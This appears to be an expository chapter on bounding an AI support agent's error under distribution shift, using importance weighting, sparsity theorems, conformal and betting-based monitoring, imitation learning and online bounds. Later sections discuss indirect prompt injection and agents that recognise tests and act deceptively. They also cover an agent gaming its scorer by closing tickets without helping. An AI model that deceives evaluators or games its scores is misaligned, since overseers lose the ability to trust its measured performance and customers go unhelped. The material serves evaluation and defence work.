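Zhu and colleagues correctly call all twelve bounds non-vacuous, but some are so low that a company would take them as a reason not to deploy. On database queries, every model from another domain had a guaranteed accuracy below 13%. Each bound also has a 5% chance of failing, and making all twelve hold together at 95% confidence raises the margin from 2.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

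The main drawback of fresh tasks is that the agent may have been answering such tickets for weeks by the time reviewers have scored enough tasks.

### Reweighting old tasks

If the company knows how much likelier each old ticket is under Q, it can use the archive instead. Let w(t) = Q(t)/P(t) be the density ratio, and weight each loss by it:

L_W = (1/n) × [ w(t_1) × loss(h, t_1) + … + w(t_n) × loss(h, t_n) ]

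The tasks come from P, so the mean of each term is

sum over t of P(t) × ( Q(t)/P(t) ) × loss(h, t) = sum over t of Q(t) × loss(h, t) = L_Q(h)

Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. If losses lie between 0 and B and the ratio never exceeds w, each weighted loss lies between 0 and w × B. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

L_Q(h) ≤ L_W + w × B × sqrt( ln(1/delta) / (2n) )

If the largest ratio is 5, the company needs 25 times as many tickets to keep the same margin, as with the density-ratio bound.

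Take the agent that failed 80 of 1,000 archive tickets, and suppose the company now restricts it to business customers, who wrote 200 of those tickets and suffered 10 of the failures. The ratio is 5 for business tickets and 0 for the rest. Three methods give quite different ceilings at delta = 0.05:

| Method | Estimate | Margin | Ceiling on L_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the ceiling on L_P by 5 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
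| Reweight all 1,000 tickets | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Use only the 200 business tickets | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Reweighting gives a tighter bound than the plain density-ratio method because it counts only the failures that matter for Q. Discarding 800 of the 1,000 tickets gives an even tighter one, because the remaining 200 are a random sample from Q and their margin is only sqrt(5) times the margin for all 1,000.

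The same method works when the ratio varies from task to task. The company keeps each task with probability w(t)/w, without looking at its loss, and the tasks it keeps are a random sample from Q. It keeps one task in w on average, so when w is 5 it needs five times as much data, rather than 25 times as much. The factor of 25 arises because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of the values being averaged.

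A bound that uses the variance of the weighted loss also avoids much of the loosening caused by large ratios. This variance is at most B² times the mean ratio under Q, which can be far below the largest ratio. When refund disputes rise from 2% to 12% of tickets, the largest ratio is 6 but the mean under Q is 1.5.

#### Infinite and very large ratios

If 1% of next month's tickets concern a product that no archived ticket mentions, their ratio is infinite. The weighted average leaves them out, so on average it is too low by up to 0.01 × B. If the company knows the new tickets' share of Q, it can correct the bound by adding that share times B. For a failure rate, where B = 1, a share of 30% adds 0.30 to the bound.

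Very large but finite ratios cause a different problem. If one archive ticket in 100,000 mentions the product, the ratio is 1,000. A sample of 1,000 tickets will almost certainly contain none of these, and the estimate will then probably be slightly too low. If the sample does contain one and the agent fails it, that ticket adds 1.0 to the estimated failure rate.

Aaronson and colleagues use a version of the ratio that ignores small groups of tasks. For an acceptable error rate ε, they define ρ as the smallest value of P(event)/Q(event) over all events with probability at least ε under Q. A rule with error at least ε under Q must then have error at least ρε under P, so a sample from P large enough to rule out the rules with error ρε or more under P also rules out those with error ε or more under Q. For rules that fit the sample perfectly, this takes slightly more than 1/ρ times as many examples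 as are needed to guarantee error below ε under P.

For the business customers, 1/ρ is 5. For the mix of business customers and 1% recalled kettles, where the largest ratio was 100, 1/ρ is about 6 at ε = 0.05, because the kettle tickets are too few to form a large enough event on their own. If tasks that P never produces make up at least ε of Q, ρ is zero and no number of examples is enough. Aaronson and colleagues think most cases of practical interest are like this.

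#### Estimated ratios

Usually the company has to estimate the ratio. A common method is to train a classifier on equal numbers of tasks from P and Q. If the classifier gives probability c that a task came from Q, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). This estimate is very sensitive to small changes in c when c is near 1. For example, a c of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, and 0.995 gives 199.

With estimated weights v(t), the mean weighted loss under P can differ from L_Q by as much as B times the average of |v(t) − w(t)| under P. Scoring more tickets doesn't reduce that error, and delta doesn't account for it. A classifier that sees only the ticket text would still give every ticket a weight near 1 after the change in refund policy.

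Importance weighting is therefore most dependable when the company sets the ratio itself. For example, it might include refund disputes in a test at ten times their usual rate to study them more closely. It then knows every weight exactly and can estimate the failure rate for the ordinary mix of tickets.

### Relying on a few features

Reweighting fails on the cat and dog photos because no training photo has a yellow pixel. The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues can still give a bound if neither the classifier nor the correct answer depends on that pixel.

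Suppose each task has N features, and the true rule f and the learned rule h each depend on at most k of them. Let d be the VC dimension of the available rules on k features, and c a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The theorem needs a sample of size

n ≥ c × ( (d + k × ln N) / ε ) × ln( 1/(delta × ε) )

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule h that makes no mistakes on the sample has an error of at most ε on Q. This holds for any Q under which the features used by h or f have the same joint distribution as under P. All other features may change in any way.

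The learned rule h is wrong exactly where it differs from f, and whether they differ depends only on the features that h or f uses. If those features have the same joint distribution under P and Q, h and f differ equally often under both, so L_Q(h) = L_P(h). An ordinary bound on L_P(h) therefore also bounds L_Q(h), and its k × ln N term accounts for the search over possible sets of features.

If the condition holds, the support agent's ceiling of 11.9% from a held-out test applies to Q unchanged, however many features the agent uses. Sparsity makes the condition easier to believe, because fewer features have to stay the same.

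#### Why both rules' features have to match

Training and deployment have to match on the features used by either the learned rule or the true rule. The learned rule may use a feature that never varied in training, as x XOR y does. An agent may also ignore a feature that the true rule uses, such as the refund policy, and start making mistakes when the policy changes.

Comparing the features one at a time isn't enough, because it can miss a change in how they are related. Suppose half the archive's tickets come from business customers, who all write in English, and half from private customers, who all write in Danish. The correct answer depends on the type of customer, but the agent has learned to go by the language. If half of next month's tickets come from businesses and half are in English, but language is unrelated to customer type, each feature has the same distribution as before and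 the agent is wrong half the time.

Aaronson and colleagues also allow an approximate match, in which ρ, calculated on the relevant features alone, is at least some number r. When no rule is perfect, the limit on the error becomes

L_Q(h) ≤ (opt + J)/r + ε

where opt is the lowest error any k-feature rule achieves on P, and J is the joint error. If opt is 0.02, J is 0.06 and r is 1/5, the ceiling is already 0.40 before adding ε.

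#### Can anyone check this for a large model?

Engineers probably cannot show at present that a large language model's output does not depend on a given feature of a ticket. The model reads every token, and a rule depends on a feature if changing that feature alone alters the output for even one input. Engineers can change a feature and look for an effect, as researchers did when they renamed files in coding tasks and found that agents solved fewer of them. When such a test finds no effect, the result covers only the kinds of input and change that the engineers tried. The true rule is even harder to inspect, since nobody has written down everything that determines whether a customer's problem is solved.

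Neural networks also mix their inputs from the first layer on, so a model that relies on a few simple quantities may still draw on every input. Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the input features. With k sums and N features, their upper bound on the VC dimension includes a term k × N instead of k × ln N. For 10 sums and a million features, this term is 10 million instead of 138.

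Their own experiment used a much simpler model. They trained a classifier on census data from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on people in Texas. A penalty on the classifier's coefficients controlled how many of the 711 columns of data it used. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for the two income groups:

| Columns used, on average | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
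|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The classifiers with 102 and 702 columns are indistinguishable on a held-out test in California, but they differ by more than nine points in Texas. The number of columns doesn't fully explain this gap, because the last step adds only 30 columns and loses 5.6 points. The weaker penalty also allows larger coefficients. Aaronson and colleagues say the experiment doesn't verify the theorem's condition, because they compared the columns one at a time and don't know which ones the true rule uses.

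A company can make half of the condition true by design. If a program passes the agent only five fields of a form, the agent's output can't depend on anything else in the ticket. The company still has to argue that nothing outside those fields has changed the correct answers. It also has to compare the fields jointly, and five fields with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations.

### Bounds that hold at every moment

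A company that has released an agent will want to monitor its results continually and stop it as soon as they turn bad. Hoeffding's bound isn't suited to this, because its guarantee holds for a number of tasks fixed in advance. If the company recalculates the bound after every task, each recalculation adds another chance that the bound is false.

The union bound is a crude solution. It assigns the check after n tickets a share delta/(n(n + 1)), as it does for an infinite list of candidates. Every ceiling then holds at once, but the margin after 1,000 tickets is 0.092 instead of 0.039. The bound is therefore valid at every *stopping time*, which is any rule for when to stop that uses only the results so far.

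The gambler from the betting-based bounds does this more efficiently. *Ville's inequality* extends Markov's inequality to limit the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/delta. If she stops betting the first time it does, her expected wealth is still at most 1, so Markov's inequality applies to the wealth she stops with.

If the hypothesis a bettor bets against is true, each bet must be fair or unfavourable to her given everything that has happened so far. The tasks can therefore come from a changing distribution and even depend on one another. This requirement is much weaker than i.i.d. sampling, but so is the conclusion, because the bets give evidence only about tasks that have already arrived. A guarantee about future tasks still needs an assumption that connects them to past ones.

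### Releasing only some of the answers

A system can also *abstain* by withholding an answer that it is likely to get wrong and passing the task to a person. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) combines abstention with betting for organisations that run their own language models and check the answers with a program.

For each question, the model writes five answers, and the more they disagree, the higher the uncertainty score. The system releases the majority answer if the score is at or below a threshold. To choose the threshold, it keeps a separate betting account for each of 15 candidates and bets against the hypothesis that the error rate at that threshold is at or above the target α. Each account bets only on answers whose scores are at or below its threshold, and its wealth grows when an answer passes the check and shrinks when one fails. With delta = 0.05, the system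 certifies a threshold once its account's wealth reaches 600. It then uses the highest certified threshold.

A strict target takes a long time to certify. Under the paper's staking rule, a gambler with no earlier bets needs about 106 consecutive answers without a failure to certify a target of 20%, and about 2,300 for 5%. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait by starting the bets on calibration data before release.

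The theorem limits the error rate among released answers to α plus a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/sqrt(N), where N is the number of released answers. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, this limit holds at all times simultaneously. However, Ville's inequality only prevents the system from certifying a threshold before it has ever been safe, so a threshold that was safe when certified can later become unsafe.

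The theorem therefore also assumes that the safe thresholds stay safe, apart from a limited drift that the company declares. A sudden change in the tickets would break this assumption. A second version of the method cancels all certificates and restarts the bets at fixed times, so the assumption only has to hold between resets.

The method requires checking every answer, including the withheld ones. If the company checks only the released answers, the guarantee still holds, but the system can never move to a more lenient threshold. The company can also check a random share of all answers. Checking one in ten makes the expected wait for certification at most ten times as long.

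#### What happened when the questions changed order

To test the method under shift, Khosravi and Huo sorted test questions by uncertainty score and rearranged them into unfavourable orders. They ran ten streams in each of 16 settings, 12 with medical exam questions and four with school mathematics. The error rate among released answers exceeded the target in none of the 160 streams, whereas a system that released every answer exceeded it in all of them.

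In nine of the 16 settings, however, the method released no answers in any stream, so it could not have exceeded the target there. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the method keeps answering in every setting. The reported mean error rate of 3.2% counts those nine settings as zero, and the mean over the other seven was about 7%.

Rearranging a fixed set of questions is a mild shift, because it changes when the questions arrive but adds no new kinds of question. In a separate experiment, where the models kept training between rounds, the method released at least half of the answers in all five settings, with no violations in 100 streams. The targets in that experiment were lenient, at 15% to 40%.

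### Conformal sets and certified thresholds

*Conformal prediction* handles uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers. Suppose a model chooses from a list of options and gives each one a probability. The company takes n calibration tasks and scores each by 1 minus the probability of the correct option. It then picks a cut-off so that a share of about 1 − α of these scores fall below it. For a new task, the set contains every option for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the cut-off.

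If the new task is *exchangeable* with the calibration tasks, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 tasks is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With the cut-off rounded up slightly, the set therefore contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − α. Exchangeability holds for i.i.d. tasks, but generally not when some tasks come from P and others from Q.

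A company might let the system act only when the set contains a single option, but the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate of those actions. For example, if the sets miss the correct option on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and all 100 are among the 400 tasks with a single option, the system is wrong on 25% of the tasks it acts on.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how such rules perform under shift, using language models that pick from a fixed list, for example to route a support ticket. The paper's own method certifies a limit on the error rate among answered tasks. It tests candidate thresholds on fresh calibration data, in order from strict to lenient. A threshold passes if the exact binomial upper bound on its error rate is below α, and testing stops at the first failure.

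The method can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most delta, here 0.1. It therefore needs no union bound over the thresholds. This guarantee covers only kinds of task for which the company has calibration data. Saeed and colleagues say that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they count how often the error rate exceeds the target.

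They ran two versions of the language model Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, three times each on nine changed sets of tasks. This gives 27 tests per model. With a target of 10%, the results were as follows, with the smaller model first in each pair:

| Rule for answering | Tasks answered | Errors among answered tasks | Tests above the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set with one option | 53.6%, 73.8% | 24.5%, 12.1% | 14, 9 |
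| Certified threshold on the highest probability | 43.4%, 55.5% | 16.0%, 7.7% | 15, 5 |
| Certified threshold on a learned uncertainty score | 37.9%, 55.8% | 6.4%, 4.8% | 5, 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 33.3%, 60.1% | 5.2%, 6.2% | 4, 6 |

The three to five violations reported in the abstract are for the simpler learned score. The full method, which adds more signals and a way to detect unfamiliar tasks, did no better overall. Five of the larger model's six violations came from one of its three runs. The tests within a run mostly share a threshold, so one lenient threshold can fail on several sets of tasks at once. At a target of 5%, the full method had no violations, but it answered none of the changed tasks with the smaller model and 1.4% of them with the larger one.

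Abstention can't help when the model is confidently wrong. When sorting bank customers' requests into 77 categories, the smaller model's accuracy before fine-tuning was 18.4%, compared with 73.3% on the original tasks. Even after fine-tuning, 30% to 60% of its most confident decisions on these requests and on a set of financial tweets were wrong. No threshold on its confidence score can give a low error rate and still let the model answer many requests.

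#### Alarms without scores

Some monitoring doesn't require scored answers. Saeed and colleagues compare the mix of options the model has recently chosen with its usual mix, and set the alarm so that at most 5% of unchanged streams trigger it. Their method detected 95% to 99% of changes in how often each option was correct. Detectors based on confidence or task content had missed these changes.

An alarm of this kind doesn't mean that the loss has risen. After fine-tuning, the smaller model was right on about 90% of the tasks with a changed mix, compared with 79% of the original ones, because the changed tasks were easier. A score based only on distance from the original tasks also did little to identify errors, ranking wrong answers above right ones only slightly more often than chance.

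SHIFT-JEV needs a labelled batch of the new tasks to restore a guarantee after a shift. In the experiments, each batch had 300 tasks for retraining the model and 260 held-out tasks, 160 of which were used to certify a new threshold. Those 160 cannot be used for retraining, and the resulting certificate covers only tasks drawn in the same way.

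## When the agent or other people change the inputs

So far, Q has stayed fixed while the company studied it, but Q can also depend on the agent. The agent's actions determine what it sees next, its release changes how customers behave, and attackers search for inputs that make it fail. The agent may also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently than it does in use. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a language-model agent's plans influence its future observations. They consider two related problems open: estimating bounds from records that aren't i.i.d., and keeping guarantees useful as deployment drifts.

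### Copying an expert

Suppose the company trains its agent to imitate its best human employee. It then shows the agent her transcripts up to each step and checks whether the agent would do what she did next. The agent differs on 1% of steps. But her actions shaped all those conversations. Once the agent has sent a customer the wrong form, it is in a conversation she would never have had, so the 1% figure no longer applies.

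Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound with the square of the episode's length. Let H be the number of steps, let each step lose between 0 and 1, and let ε be the agent's average error rate on the expert's steps. Then

(agent's expected loss) ≤ (expert's expected loss) + H² × ε

To see why, suppose the agent and the expert work on the same ticket, and the customer replies identically to both until their actions differ. By the union bound, they disagree somewhere along the expert's path with probability at most H × ε. Once they disagree, the agent can lose at most 1 more than the expert on each remaining step, so at most H more in total.

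With an error rate of 1% at every step, the extra loss is as follows:

| Steps | Errors stay isolated | Agent never recovers | Ceiling, H² × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37 | 100 |

The ceiling is higher than the figures in the third column because an average error rate of 1% could come entirely from the first step, where an error can affect every later step.

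Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call the bound tight and give an example due to Kääriäinen. In the example, a rule that predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one is wrong 1% of the time when it gets the correct previous item. If it has to use its own previous prediction instead, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items.

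### Collecting data under the agent's own policy

The remedy is to ask the expert about situations that the agent itself gets into. Ross and colleagues call their method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert at work and train a first agent to copy her.
2. Let the agent handle new tickets, and ask her what she would have done at each step it reached.
3. Add her answers to the data and train the next agent on everything collected so far.
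4. Repeat, then keep the agent that does best in validation.

If an agent disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the H steps in its own episodes, its expected loss is at most the expert's plus u × H × ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong form leads to two extra messages, u is about 2, and an agent that errs on 1% of 100 steps adds a loss of at most about 2. If a wrong action deletes the customer's account, u can be as large as H, and the bound again grows quadratically with H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that being able to question the expert doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

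The data from successive rounds aren't i.i.d., because each agent depends on the earlier rounds. Ross and colleagues therefore use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which requires only that each term have a known range and mean zero given everything before it. The number of rounds their proof needs grows with H² × ln(1/delta).

A company that only wants a bound on the finished agent can run it on whole tickets, without the expert's answers. Each episode's loss then includes the consequences of the agent's own mistakes. An archive alone can't supply these episodes, because the customer's second message in an archived ticket replies to a human employee rather than to the agent. The company needs live or simulated customers, and simulated customers may behave differently from real ones.

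### When a release changes the population

An agent can also affect later episodes. If it approves refunds whenever a customer mentions damage in transit, more customers will mention it. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and co-authors named this problem *performative prediction*. Let Q(h) be the distribution of tasks that arises once agent h is in use. The company wants to bound the loss of h on Q(h), but before release it has only tickets from customers who dealt with the previous agent.

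Retraining every month may or may not solve this. Suppose the agent tells customers the typical compensation for a late parcel, and the average claim is 100 kroner plus half the figure it announces. Each month, it announces the previous month's average claim. If the first announced figure is 100 kroner, the average claim rises to 150, then 175, and approaches 200. The announced figure is always too low for the current month, even though it was accurate for the previous one. If customers instead added 1.2 kroner for every krone announced, the claims would grow without limit.

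Perdomo and co-authors proved that repeated retraining converges if the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the system. In the example, customers must add less than one krone per krone announced. Retraining settles on a *stable* system, which is already the best choice for the population its release produces. Data collected under that system come from the same distribution as its future inputs, so an ordinary bound applies. But a different system might have attracted easier tasks and had a lower loss. The proof also requires a smooth, strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which rules out pass/fail scores and the usual training of neural networks.

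The company can release the agent to a random 5% of customers and score their tickets, which gives a valid bound for a release of that size. The bound may not hold for a full release, because customers learn from one another which phrases work.

### Inputs chosen to make the agent fail

An attacker chooses tickets rather than drawing them from P. Suppose the agent has handled 1,000 random tickets without leaking an address, so the exact binomial 95% upper bound on its leak rate is 0.3%. If the rate were that high, someone who sent the agent another 1,000 random tickets would obtain at least one address with 95% probability. Real attackers do better than random search because they can refine messages that nearly worked. Once a message succeeds, they can send it again every day, so a failure with a probability of one in a million under P can make up most of Q.

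The attacker may not be the customer, because anyone who can write to the web pages, emails or database records an agent reads can plant instructions there. This is called *indirect prompt injection*. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, explain that language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. They cite a benchmark of 1,054 such attacks, about a quarter of which succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, which is now an old model. If those attacks were independent draws from some population of attacks, Hoeffding's margin would be only 0.038. But the success rate rose when the planted instructions were reinforced, so even a modest change to the attacks can invalidate the ceiling calculated from that margin.

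The company can bound the worst of several attacks if it lists them in advance. With 20 attacks, each tried on 1,000 random tickets, the union bound gives a margin of 0.055 for all of them at once. The bound doesn't cover attacks that aren't on the list. To limit the damage from those, the company needs restrictions that hold for every input, such as a hard cap in the refund tool.

### Mistake bounds

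*Online learning* theory gives guarantees even when an opponent chooses the tasks. The learner handles one task at a time and finds out the correct answer after each. Without a distribution there is no expected loss over tasks, so the theory bounds the learner's total number of mistakes instead.

Suppose the company has M = 1,000 filters for spotting planted instructions, and one of them is always right, though nobody knows which. The company follows the majority of the filters that have made no mistake so far. Each time the majority is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining filters. So the company makes at most log2(M) mistakes, or nine here, whatever the attacker sends and however long the attack lasts.

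Usually no filter is perfect. The company can then pick a filter at random for each task, giving each a weight of e^(−η × its total loss so far), where η is a positive number fixed in advance. The weights add up to M at the start. On each task, their sum shrinks by a factor equal to the mean of e^(−η × loss) over the random choice of filter. By Hoeffding's lemma, that factor is at most

e^(−η × (expected loss on this task) + η²B²/8)

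After T tasks, the sum is still at least as large as the weight of the best filter. Taking logarithms and choosing the best η gives

(expected total loss) ≤ (total loss of the best filter) + B × sqrt( T × ln(M) / 2 )

Per task, the extra loss is B × sqrt( ln(M) / (2T) ), which is the union bound's margin with the delta term removed. With 1,000 filters and 1,000 tasks it is 0.059. Both results use Hoeffding's lemma, but an ordinary generalisation bound relies on the tasks being random, while this one relies on the company drawing its filter at random. The attacker must not see the draw before choosing the task. Ross and colleagues use the same kind of guarantee for DAgger by treating each round of data as one task chosen by an opponent.

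This guarantee requires different assumptions. Someone has to score every filter on every task, including how the unused filters would have done. The guarantee is also only relative to the best filter, so if an attack gets past all 1,000 of them, the company can fail on every task and the bound will still hold.

When an opponent chooses the inputs, a small VC dimension doesn't limit the number of mistakes either. Rules that answer yes below some cut-off on a line and no above it have a VC dimension of 1 and are easy to learn from random samples. But an opponent can always pick a point in the middle of the range where the cut-off might still lie, then declare the learner's answer wrong. Some cut-off still fits all the answers so far, so the opponent can force mistakes indefinitely.

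### Agents that recognise tests

Aaronson and colleagues motivate their work on sparsity with the problem of *deceptive alignment*. If an AI trained on millions of examples of moral behaviour also does well on new examples of the same kind, it may have learned either to be moral or to appear moral during training and pursue other goals after deployment. They argue that if the AI can tell training from deployment, no external probe during training can distinguish the two cases. These correspond to the indistinguishable pair f and g, with the signs of a test in place of the red pixel.

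Their theorem doesn't remove the difficulty, because its condition fails for exactly the systems that are a concern. A deceptive rule uses a feature that indicates whether the current task is a test, and that feature has one value throughout testing and another once the system is in use. A learner that favours rules with few features would tend to avoid this extra one, but isn't guaranteed to.

The argument doesn't rule out looking inside the network. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways. They conclude that standard testing can't assure the safety of widely deployed general systems, and that researchers need to understand how the structure of the data shapes the structure of the trained model. Inspection may have limits too. In *Theory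 and AI Alignment*, Aaronson expects that in the worst case, some information about a network's behaviour could be cryptographically hidden in its weights.

Researchers measure whether models recognise tests by asking them to sort transcripts into tests and real use, and by searching their written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Frontier models sort transcripts clearly better than chance, and developers have reported such remarks in their own safety evaluations. Both methods can miss recognition that a model never writes down. In some experiments, suppressing a model's internal signs of recognising a test made it misbehave more often, but a model may also recognise a test and behave just as it would in real use.

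The total variation bound also covers deceptive agents, since an agent can't react to a difference it can't observe. For an agent that receives all its inputs at the start, the failure rate in use exceeds the rate in testing by at most the total variation distance between test and real inputs, provided that the same answers count as failures in both settings. If a classifier can sort equal numbers of test and real inputs with 80% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.6. An agent that failed 8% of its tests might then fail 68% of real tasks. More realistic tests reduce the distance, but it is hard to show that an agent can't tell them from real tasks.

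### Is deception a kind of distribution shift?

Aaronson claims that alignment can be seen as a problem of generalising outside the training distribution. Any model that a reputable company releases will presumably have answered in testing that it wants to be helpful and harmless, but it may not act that way in deployment, on prompts unlike those it was trained on.

One objection to the word "shift" is that it suggests a system goes wrong because its new tasks are unfamiliar, when a deceptive system might understand both settings well and behave differently on purpose. A theory that handled changing distributions wouldn't necessarily solve that problem. The limit of nine mistakes doesn't depend on a distribution, so it holds under shift, but it doesn't control which tasks go wrong. A filter could behave well on thousands of harmless emails and make its single mistake on the one that empties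 the company's bank account. Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that weights every computable hypothesis by its description length, has guarantees that don't assume i.i.d. data, but they have the same weakness.

The objection affects the choice of remedy but not the arithmetic, because L_Q exceeds L_P by the same amount whether the agent was confused or deceptive. More varied training tasks should help an agent that fails on unfamiliar tickets, but they might just teach a deceptive agent to recognise tests more reliably.

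### Measured and intended loss

A bound limits the loss that the scorer records, which may not be the loss the company cares about. Suppose a ticket counts as solved whenever the agent marks it closed, and the agent has learned to cheat by closing some tickets without helping the customer. Out of 1,000 tickets, it leaves 50 open and closes 250 without helping. Its loss is 0.05 if those 250 count as successes and 0.30 if they count as failures. Hoeffding's margin is 0.039 under either rule, and scoring more tickets wouldn't show which rule is right.

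When scores are pass/fail, the two losses are related by

(intended loss) ≤ (measured loss) + Pr[the scorer passes an episode that should fail]

The company can estimate the last term by having people recheck a random sample of episodes. Suppose the grading program marks 80 of 1,000 episodes as failures, which gives an exact upper bound of 9.6% on the rate of failures it reports. Reviewers then check 300 other random episodes and find six that the program wrongly passed, which gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the rate of such errors. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the rate of failure at the intended task is at most 13.5% with at least 90% confidence. Any episode that deceives the reviewers still counts as a success.

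### Scoring a random sample of real episodes

Many of these problems become easier if the company waits until the end of the month and scores a random sample from its log of real episodes. The log is fixed by then, and the randomness comes from the company's sampling, so Hoeffding's inequality applies even if customers adapted, attackers took part or one episode influenced the next. If 80 of 1,000 sampled episodes failed, the company can be 95% confident that at most 11.9% of the month's episodes did, which is fewer than 2,400 failures in a log of 20,000.

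| Source of the problem | What the sample covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions change what it sees next | The full effect within each episode | Tasks longer than those in the log |
| The release changes the population | Customers' reactions so far | Later reactions, or a wider release |
| Attackers search for failures | The share of episodes in which attacks succeeded | New attacks, and rare but very costly ones |
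| The agent recognises tests | Its behaviour in real use | Behaviour it saves for a rare occasion |
| The scorer accepts cheating | Nothing, unless the scoring changes | The intended loss |

For the fourth row, the agent must not be able to tell from anything it sees which episodes the company will score. If reviewers always check refunds above 1,000 kroner, for example, an agent could learn to behave well only on those. Choosing the sample after the episodes have ended removes that cue.

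Like sequential monitoring, the sample covers only episodes that have already happened, so it can't undo a disaster. If an agent misbehaves on just one of the month's 20,000 episodes, the sample of 1,000 has a 5% chance of including it.
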